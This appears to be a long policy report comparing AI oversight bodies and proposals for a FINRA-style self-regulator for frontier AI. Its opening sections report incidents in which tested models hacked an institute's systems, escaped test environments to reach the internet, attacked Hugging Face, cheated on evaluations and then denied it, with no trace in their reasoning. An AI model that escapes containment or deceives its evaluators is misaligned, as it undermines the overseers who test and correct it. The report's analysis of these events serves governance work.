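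In the week of that announcement, the institute disclosed that a model it was examining had tried to hack its testing systems. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that the attempt did no damage and that the institute has since tightened its security. Every frontier model in the institute's latest evaluations tried to cheat. Some looked up answers online against the rules, and others entered systems outside the test. They rarely admitted it when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning.

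This was probably the most useful technical information any of the bodies published that summer. It showed that the problem extended beyond one company's laboratory, and that developers cannot rely on a model's own account of what it did. It also means that outside testing carries some of the same risk. Anthropic's models had reached the internet through an outside firm's test environment. A government institute that runs the same kind of test needs to contain the models equally well.

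UK AISI did not name the developer of the model that attacked its systems, so the model's customers could not draw any conclusions. It could investigate the other break-ins only if the companies invited it to. OpenAI and Anthropic went to private evaluators instead. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR.

### Washington's tests and guidance

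The White House's most visible step came on 3 August, when an official said the government had finished the details of its voluntary hacking tests. Rozen reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests, and that Anthropic was due at a meeting about them the next day. President Trump had ordered the tests in June, in Executive Order 14409, with a deadline at the start of August, so the timing may simply reflect that deadline rather than a response to the break-ins.

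The tests would not have suited the Hugging Face case well anyway. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking, and it had no plans to share the research model. A government test of that model's abilities would not have revealed the security gaps in the environment around it.

CAISI's closest contribution was a document it published that autumn on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which is when these incidents occurred. Following it is voluntary. NIST published two related papers in November. Its bulletin on incident management draws on a workshop held before any of the break-ins became public. Its draft taxonomy for agent security classifies attacks on agents, but these break-ins were attacks by agents.

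Standards committees usually take years to write a standard, so they could hardly have produced a new one in the time available. Existing standards would not have helped much either. Anthropic has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the auditors who certify it check only a sample of records. The six runs that Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500 it searched, so auditors would have been very unlikely to come across one.

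### California's threshold

California was the only state with a frontier-model law in force that was designed for incidents like these, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident may be too narrow to cover them. Arnold and Llerena thought it far from clear that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic sent one. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws leave the same question open.

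The law requires so little detail that California would have learned hardly anything from a report anyway. In July Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know, including how OpenAI had detected the break-in, which safeguards were off and whether anyone had seen earlier warnings. OpenAI answered many of these questions in August, though no law required it to and the answer about earlier warnings was embarrassing.

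State prosecutors may get further, because they can investigate without waiting for a report. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, and Alabama has opened one too, according to a machine-written entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

### Who knew, who could ask and who changed course

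The police heard first, although Hugging Face could not tell them who to look for. Among the bodies that deal with AI, the evidence of early knowledge is strongest for the Commission. In their announcements, the companies do not mention telling CAISI or UK AISI.

Since 2 August the AI Office has also been the body best able to insist on answers. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that being based in the US does not exempt a developer from the office's authority. CAISI and UK AISI depend on the companies' cooperation.

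Neither company credits any public body with the changes it made. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another machine-written entry, adds that the company temporarily halted training. OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused a stage of training for its next products. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

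These were expensive decisions, and OpenAI announced them two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Both companies knew the office's powers were coming, which may have encouraged them, but the only cause on record is OpenAI's publication of what happened, which Anthropic says led it to begin its review.

The Centre for European Policy, a think tank, objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the public knows only what two companies chose to disclose about the break-in. It notes that in aviation, independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

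Earlier disclosure might have prevented some of the harm. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet. If a rule had required OpenAI to tell other developers then, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner, while its own models were still getting out.

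## Speed, staff and independence compared

Anyone designing a new body to regulate frontier AI developers has to decide how quickly it should work, whom it can afford to hire and who may give it orders. Existing bodies differ a good deal on all three.

### From mandate to result

The table measures time from the day each project became official. The starting point is the act of Congress for the AI RMF, the AI Act's entry into force for the EU code, the Commission's request for the European standard on quality management (EN 18286), and President Trump's order for the US testing framework.

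| Instrument | Mandate | Result | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | January 2021 | January 2023 | 24 months | 25 months |
| EU code of practice | August 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months | 11 months |
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | July 2026 | 23 months | 38 months |
| US testing framework | June 2026 | Finished August 2026, unpublished | 2 months | 2 months to finish; no public text after 6 |

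Deadlines explain much of the difference. NIST missed its deadline by less than a month, and the EU code was ten weeks late. The code had more than 1,400 participants and still took less than half as long as the AI RMF, so wide consultation doesn't have to be slow. In both cases the drafters could overrule the people who commented. CEN and CENELEC, however, have to win the votes of their national members, which is probably part of why EN 18286 was more than a year late.

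The US framework is the fastest of the four only if an unpublished text counts as a result. The EU code had gone through two complete public drafts within six months of its own mandate.

NIST's second draft was clearer than its first, but ChatGPT came out before the final version, and NIST took another eighteen months to publish its profile on generative AI. The EU code was also revised in response to comments, but companies got the final version only three weeks before their duties began. EN 18286 has the agreement of national standards bodies across Europe and gives companies a presumption of conformity. But reaching agreement took time, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI largely because the standards were late.

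The US government consulted on its framework, but narrowly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. Industry had also influenced the order behind the framework. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says some industry officials wanted to cut the draft's 90-day review to 14 days; the signed order allows 30 days.

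A slower and more open process might have settled some basic points. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI had just lost its early access to American models because the second point was unclear.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the subject changes. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, task length would grow about 2.6-fold in the eleven months that the EU code took and 27-fold in the 38 months that EN 18286 took. A standard that listed specific hacking tests would be out of date after 38 months. EN 18286 mostly covers how a company organises its work and keeps its records, and these practices change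 much more slowly.

### Money, staff and pay

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Congress set that amount as a maximum, providing "up to $10,000,000" for the centre out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The think tank IFP puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

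A bill in the House of Representatives would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has said the centre will need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. IFP estimates that even a "limited" CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year.

Britain spends far more on its AI testing body than the United States does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says CAISI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. The United States therefore has the less well-funded body, even though it has most of the frontier developers. OpenAI, one of those developers, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

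The figure of 36 people cited for the AI Office comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and is the size of the office's evaluation unit in July 2026. The number is plausible, since Agence Europe separately counted 40 safety staff, but the headline understates the whole enforcement effort. Agence Europe counted 140 employees across the office, and some of those outside the unit also work on enforcement, for instance on copyright. The Commission has requested 38 extra posts, which would roughly double the unit if they all went to it.

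| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million (FedScoop); about $15 million with the loan (IFP) | Room for about 33, on the assumptions below |
| UK AISI | About $80 million, implied by ABC News | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own account |
| AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | About 140, with 36 in the evaluation unit (Stan) |

All three bodies compete for staff with the companies they examine. US law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000 a year. In 2025, UK AISI advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly the same amount, which it could reach only by adding a special allowance to the normal civil service salary. The AI Office uses the EU's general pay scales. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs with base salaries well above $300,000, and their employees usually also get shares.

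If each CAISI employee earned $200,000 and cost another $100,000 in pension, office and equipment, the centre's $10 million would pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computing. If it raised salaries to $400,000 to compete with developers, it could afford only 20. Public bodies can offer other attractions, such as access to several companies' unreleased models and work in the public interest, and UK AISI has evidently recruited well. But a researcher with a mortgage in San Francisco may not be able to stay on a public salary for long.

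### Independence from government and from industry

A body is independent of government if politicians cannot stop its staff from running a test, publishing a result or opening a case. It is independent of industry if it can do its job without the consent or money of the companies it oversees, and without relying on staff who expect to work for them. A body can have one kind without the other. The NSA takes no money from AI developers but answers to the president, while the European standards committee on AI is outside the president's control but includes many experts employed by companies.

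CAISI has become less independent of government since 2025, and its mission has moved closer to industry. When the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, NIST (2025) described the new centre in a presentation as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. A contact point and a tester both benefit from a company's trust, but they need different relationships with it because a tester must sometimes report unwelcome findings.

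In 2026 the centre's leadership changed repeatedly:

- April: Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, starts as director on a Monday. The White House forces him out on Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report.
- April: Chris Fall replaces him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invites two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.
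- July: Fall resigns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- October: the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they will report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials. The October report, which cites a current White House official, makes it more credible. That official's stated reason was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

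The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied in a statement that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. Some people told the Associated Press that officials near the president may get more attention and perhaps more money, and a centre with $10 million could use both. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry, though no altered finding has come to light. If the White House did so, the centre's loss of independence from government would also mean a loss of independence from industry.

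The best evidence of interference is that the centre has stopped publishing test results. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to ask about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. The Associated Press's claim that the centre no longer publishes its research is too broad, since it released draft guidance on measuring uplift later in November. But unlike guidance on how to test, a test result might embarrass a company or the White House.

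Burns's removal is harder to interpret, but it looks more like a political decision than a policy on conflicts of interest. Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and a rule against hiring testers straight from companies whose models they would test would protect the centre from industry influence. But the White House acted after the centre had hired him and didn't point to any general rule, and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time.

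The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members are politicians and take the final decision on any fine. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the EU's courts can review their decisions, so the office has more legal protection from political pressure than CAISI. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, promotes European AI companies and proposes changes to the AI Act. A commissioner could delay a case against an American developer for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary caution.

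Of the three, the AI Office is the most independent of industry, because it can demand documents and access to models. The British government pays UK AISI's staff, so companies have no control over its budget, but the institute needs a developer's consent to test any unreleased model. It also has no statute to protect it from British ministers.

### Fast, expert and independent at once

A pessimist could conclude from these cases that a body can have at most two of speed, expertise and independence. The agencies behind the US testing framework have expertise and finished it in two months, but they answer to the president and consulted mainly the companies they would test. The European standards committee has expertise too, and no politician controls its text, but its first standard took more than three years.

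The EU code is the best example of a case where independence did not slow the work down. Independent experts led the drafting, finished in less than a year and produced a safety chapter that, according to CSET, goes far beyond what companies were doing. The approaching legal deadline probably made them faster. The example is imperfect because developers won some changes and the Commission had to approve the result. The experts' job was also temporary, and a permanent regulator would find it harder to keep people of that standard.

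Giving up independence doesn't reliably make a body faster either. NIST has still not published the revision of the AI RMF that the White House ordered in July 2025. CAISI lost two directors in about three months while coming under closer control. Political direction may have sped up the testing framework, but it has left CAISI with less expertise and fewer public results.

UK AISI has expert staff and works quickly, but it has no legal right to access developers' models. Parliament could grant that right without cutting the institute's research staff or adding a committee. Developers might then volunteer less, since the institute could compel them, but they could no longer withhold a model because the US government had asked them to.

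Governance bodies do seem to face a trade-off between expertise and independence from industry. Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer, and many could go back for a higher salary. A body that hires them freely will have staff judging their former colleagues and perhaps their next employer, but it will miss things if it refuses to hire them. The AI Office faces the same choice with outside testers.

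A body that pays well can ease this problem by asking new employees to sell their shares in AI companies and, after they leave, to wait a year or two before returning to one. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times CAISI's current budget, but less than a third of what Britain appears to spend on UK AISI.

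## Proposals for an industry-funded regulator under government supervision

Frontier developers could easily pay for fifty such specialists themselves. Several 2026 proposals would have the industry pay for them through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for the industry under a government agency's supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that Congress has used SROs for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The proposals for AI mostly copy FINRA, the SRO for securities brokers.

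### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join. It has more than 3,200 member firms, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy. Members fund it through fees based on factors such as their revenue and staff size.

FINRA's staff draft its rules, and most take effect only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. The SEC can also change or delete a rule on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. If they find that a broker put pensioners' savings into risky bonds without asking whether the clients could afford a loss, the broker will probably settle. If it contests the finding, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case, and the broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then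 to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from a fine to expulsion, which usually ends a firm's business as a broker.

The board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent tie to one.

This system took decades to develop. The 1934 securities law left the exchanges largely to govern themselves, and SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared the government's role to a shotgun "behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress found gaps in the exchanges' self-regulation and in 1975 gave the SEC much more control over rules and discipline. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983.

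### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on how to test and secure frontier models. In 2025 its members also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

Developers can stay out of the forum, members can ignore its advice without being fined, and no government agency reviews its work. It would have trouble going much further alone, because competitors that agree to delay or limit their products may break antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours SROs for AI, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on them. Thomas wants a statute that would exempt safety rules from antitrust law.

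### From a proposal to a stalled order

Thomas first proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. The government's actions in June made the idea much more attractive to developers. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from the company's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then pressured OpenAI, which significantly changed its Sol model before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

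The testing agreements gave officials no power to stop a release, so they improvised with export law and persuasion. Developers had no published rule on what would trigger a restriction and no obvious way to appeal one.

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight. Google proposed a body called "FARO" with the same structure as FINRA. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a Frontier AI Standards Body on the same model, and he told Axios he wanted it working by the end of the year. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct regulation by the government. Such broad support from the companies concerned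 may mean that the plan is sensible, or that they don't expect it to burden them much.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It would let financial firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, set safety standards jointly with AI developers. It was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

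The administration later circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO internally, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas says Congress would have to make membership compulsory and the rules binding, so an order could have achieved only part of the plan. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust law, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow the agreement's standards.

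### The accord of September and its deadlines

President Trump chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to adopt internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the document's only reference to law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

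Under the pact, companies regulate themselves without a common organisation. Each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and no agency approves either. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the pact. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that officials believe outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. This is presumably because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. The threat of a suit works best against companies with public shareholders, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing.

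In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to develop AI policy over 120 days, which should end around February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows FINRA well. The group's members disagree about regulation. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael fear that it would slow developers down or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair, said the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, which would leave little room for a single SRO.

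On 3 December the White House published the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of early December, no SRO for AI exists. The administration does not appear to have adopted or publicly rejected Bessent's plan, and Hassabis will almost certainly miss his target.

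### Hassabis's plan and Thomas's

Hassabis proposed a body in outline. Thomas filled in most of what an outline leaves open, and disagreed with parts of it.

| | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that count as "frontier" on the body's own capability benchmarks | Anyone with a model trained on 10^26 or more operations; the supervisor can change the threshold |
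| Supervisor | The federal government | CAISI, rebuilt as a regulator inside the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
| Board | Independent technical experts, open-source representatives and, presumably, developers | Industry governors elected by the members, plus two or three more independent governors than that |
| Rule-making | The body writes test protocols, with government agencies and national laboratories | Staff draft, the board approves and the supervisor must agree; the supervisor can write a rule if the SRO fails to |
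| Enforcement | Voluntary tests at first; later a condition of release in the US | Compulsory tests and audits, with penalties and appeals |
| Funding | Leading developers | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
| Foreign models | Covered if the developer wants American users | Same rules but no vote; cloud companies may offer only certified versions |
| Open-weight models | Not exempt; the open-source community has a voice on the board | The supervisor keeps a register of cleared models, and those who deploy them answer for their use |

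Accounts of Hassabis's plan differ on how long testers would have. Kahn says developers would submit models at least 30 days before release, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, say up to 30 days. Only under Kahn's version could testers have six weeks if they needed them.

The threshold determines both who has to obey the rules and who votes on them. If existing members controlled it, they could set it low to burden a start-up with costs, or high to keep a newcomer from voting. Thomas therefore has the supervisor set the threshold, while Hassabis leaves it to the body itself.

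Thomas rejects the SEC, Bessent's choice of supervisor. It has the most expertise in overseeing SROs, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Thomas prefers CAISI, which has the technical expertise. He accepts that the president would control CAISI, like any other agency, now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*. His design relies on the SRO's board for independence, since only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

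He also expects an SRO to do the minimum, because its members would have little reason to write more rules once they had satisfied the statute. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Developers would normally prefer to write the rule themselves.

Thomas assumes that employing a good AI engineer would cost roughly $1 million a year. Each developer would also name safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO before they could sign off on a test. Officers could lose their licence for approving a false result, but could take it to another employer if they resigned in protest.

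### One disputed test result

Rowan, the model that the invented developer Alder trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would be too small for Thomas's SRO. Suppose that Alder trains a successor, Hazel, with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

Alder now has to join. Suppose too that the SRO has a rule, approved by CAISI, under which a developer may sell a model to the general public only if it completes no more than 60 of 100 practice break-ins. (The rule and the scores are invented; the procedure is Thomas's.)

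Alder's testers get 52, and its safety officer signs the result. The SRO's examiners, who work separately from the test's designers, get 66. Alder objects that the examiners gave Hazel tools no ordinary criminal has.

The dispute first goes through a process meant to find a remedy. The two sides might agree to repeat the test with different tools, or Alder might restrict Hazel's hacking features to vetted security firms and release the rest. Thomas expects nearly every case to end at this stage. If this one doesn't, it goes to formal adjudication, and Alder can then appeal to the SRO's board, to CAISI and to a federal court.

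Some of the governors on the board that hears Alder's appeal would come from Alder's competitors, which benefit while Hazel stays off the market. Thomas counts rivalry as an advantage because members will want the SRO to examine their rivals closely. That is plausible for examinations, but rivalry makes a competitor a poor judge of an appeal, and Thomas has no rule on when a governor should step aside.

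He sets no deadlines for appeals either. If adjudication and each of the three appeals took two months, Hazel would wait eight months, and by then Alder might have a better model to sell. The Cato Institute proposes that Congress set the deadlines in advance and decide whether a company may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

### Capture by a few large firms

Some critics expect capture because an AI SRO would have so few members. FINRA has 3,200, so no single broker matters much, but an AI SRO might have five or six, and they could easily agree on what they want. Thomas replies that developers rarely want the same thing, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. A company with strong cybersecurity, for example, would welcome strict rules on it. But this reply fails wherever all members share an interest, as they would in shorter tests or lower penalties.

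The next premise is that a body serves whoever pays for it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer could switch to an agency that rated more generously, whereas a developer would have to pay the only SRO. Thomas's levy would further weaken the link between funding and influence, because providers of computing power would pay it and pass the cost on to all their customers, and Congress would set its upper and lower limits. Google would still pay as a provider and vote as a developer, but it couldn't withhold the money.

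Nguyen and colleagues would go further and split the work among different funders and institutions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe". Companies would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions such as the research organisation RAND would run the tests. Developers would have to commit money together with access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

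The last premise concerns the board, to which Thomas would give an independent majority. He would also require each new independent governor to win the support of most of the industry governors, because he wants governors whom companies respect. But this rule would let the companies keep out anyone with a reputation for being strict, and over ten years that could matter more than the independents' two or three extra seats.

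Even the public majority on FINRA's board may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on a small website, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. The public majority dates from a 1996 case in which the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its own members. If the report is right, an AI statute should set the balance of public and industry seats rather than leave it to the SRO and a friendly supervisor.

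### The constitutional objection

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, that Congress could not lawfully create such a body at all:

1. Writing binding rules for companies and enforcing federal law against them is executive power.
2. Only officers appointed in the way the Constitution lays down, usually by the president with the Senate's consent, may use that power.
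3. FINRA's staff use it, and nobody has appointed them in that way.
4. FINRA is therefore unconstitutional, and an AI body like it would be too.

Defenders of SROs mostly dispute the third step. They argue that the SEC holds the power because it approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and that FINRA only assists it. The courts have not adopted Morgan's conclusion. His group argued for it in a brief supporting one side in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. In April 2026, a federal district court rejected a broad challenge to FINRA by the brokerage Alpine Securities.

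A narrower objection has had more success, because courts let private bodies help with regulation only while they remain subordinate to public officials. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules. Alder's lawyers could argue that a private body that keeps Hazel off the market is doing much the same thing.

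Thomas's design meets this objection fairly well, because CAISI would approve every rule, hear appeals and have its own power to enforce. To be safe, Congress could also require CAISI to confirm any ban on a release before it takes effect. But the Cato Institute points out that each safeguard adds approvals and delays, which an SRO was supposed to avoid. Each safeguard also gives the president, through CAISI, another way to influence the board. Thomas designed the board to be beyond the president's reach, which is the independence he values most, but Morgan considers that independence unlawful.

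The Cato Institute would instead have several private bodies write and run tests, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking. Only agencies could impose penalties or block a release. Competition among evaluators might improve the tests, but it would also bring back the credit-rating problem, because developers would look for the easiest examiner. The institute acknowledges this danger and proposes that CAISI set a common minimum standard. Hoefer would keep the single SRO but have it expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it.

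### Nothing settled to enforce

A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker has the capital that the rules require. One objection to a similar regulator for AI is that its examiners would have nothing as well defined to measure. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI adviser at NIST and a former chief AI officer at the NSA, write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, the benchmark can't distinguish between them. Testers don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may not stay accurate for long, because the developer may change the model the next week.

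Chance alone could decide Hazel's case. If the model's true success rate were 58%, within the limit, it would still complete more than 60 of 100 independent tasks about three times in ten. With 1,000 tasks, it would exceed 60% about one time in ten. More tasks would not settle the dispute over which tools to give the model, and that choice can affect the result far more. When CAISI's predecessor designed new attacks for one agent, the attacks' success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

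Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a new body should begin by certifying how companies test and monitor their models, and should say openly that its early results are provisional. This would make the SRO's certification similar to that under ISO/IEC 42001, where auditors can find every procedure in order at a company with a dangerous model. With Thomas's milder penalties, the SRO could act on uncertain scores. A borderline result could lead to extra tests or closer monitoring, which would do a developer little harm if the result was wrong. The SRO would ban a release only when the model was far above the limit and several testers agreed.

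### FINRA's own record

If FINRA is too soft on brokers, a regulator modelled on it might be too soft on AI developers. Kahn collects evidence that FINRA is too soft. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

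SLCG's figure of 13 is open to question, because it worked from public information and its clients make their living from disputes with brokers, but the figure of zero is harder to explain. Thomas's main remedy is to let the supervisor punish an SRO that neglects its duty and enforce the rules itself. The SEC has long had similar powers over FINRA, but they evidently haven't satisfied its critics.

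A better defence of an industry-funded regulator is that the alternatives look worse. Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages, including million-dollar salaries, levy funding and freedom from slow procedures. Thomas observes that it has never given a direct regulator all of these but has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. Kahn thinks FINRA may be a poor model but may still be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept.

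That defence is much weaker for a body that developers may ignore. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Hassabis would wait until the tests had proved effective, but he doesn't say who would decide that. Hoefer cites FINRA's history as a precedent for starting voluntarily, but nearly half a century passed between the 1934 law and compulsory membership.

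### What it would take from NIST, CAISI and the AI Office

The plan takes from NIST the idea that people who understand the technology should draft the guidance. Unlike the AI RMF, it would have someone other than the developer set limits on risk. NIST would keep its standards work but lose CAISI's testing.

CAISI already tests models by agreement with developers. Under Thomas's plan, developers could no longer refuse testing, and neither they nor the White House could easily end the SRO's access. But CAISI would still be politically weak, and that weakness would matter more than it does now. A White House that can move CAISI's officials into its own offices could also have them reject a rule, cut the SRO's budget or veto a governor.

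Another problem is that Thomas proposes a levy to fund the SRO but does not explain how to fund the supervisor. An SRO with 100 engineers at $1 million each would spend $100 million a year on them, ten times CAISI's current budget. A supervisor with a budget as small as CAISI's would have to take most of the SRO's technical claims on trust, and courts might then doubt that it was supervising the SRO at all.

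The AI Office offers a model of legal power over access, with penalties for those who refuse. The EU relies on developers to declare how much computation they used. A levy on computing power could partly reduce this reliance by creating a second set of records. If Alder claimed that Hazel was below the threshold, the SRO could compare the claim with the levy Alder's cloud provider had paid. This would not work for a developer that owns its data centres. The AI Office has also been slow to use its powers. Thomas's SRO might act sooner, because it would risk losing cases to the supervisor if it waited.

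The two designs would have dealt differently with the break-ins of 2026. Hassabis's regulator would test models before release, so it would have missed the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Thomas's examiners would also audit training, and models would have to pass tests even for internal use. The examiners might have asked why OpenAI's test environment had a route to the internet.

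Nguyen and colleagues note that a private body with early access to every American frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for espionage, whereas FINRA has never produced a finding that was a national security secret. They want the body to sort its results into three tiers from the start: unclassified ratings, findings that stay confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. Allied governments would also have seats, because officials in Brussels or Seoul are unlikely to trust a certificate from a body funded by American companies.

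## Proposals for government certification, licensed auditors and an international board

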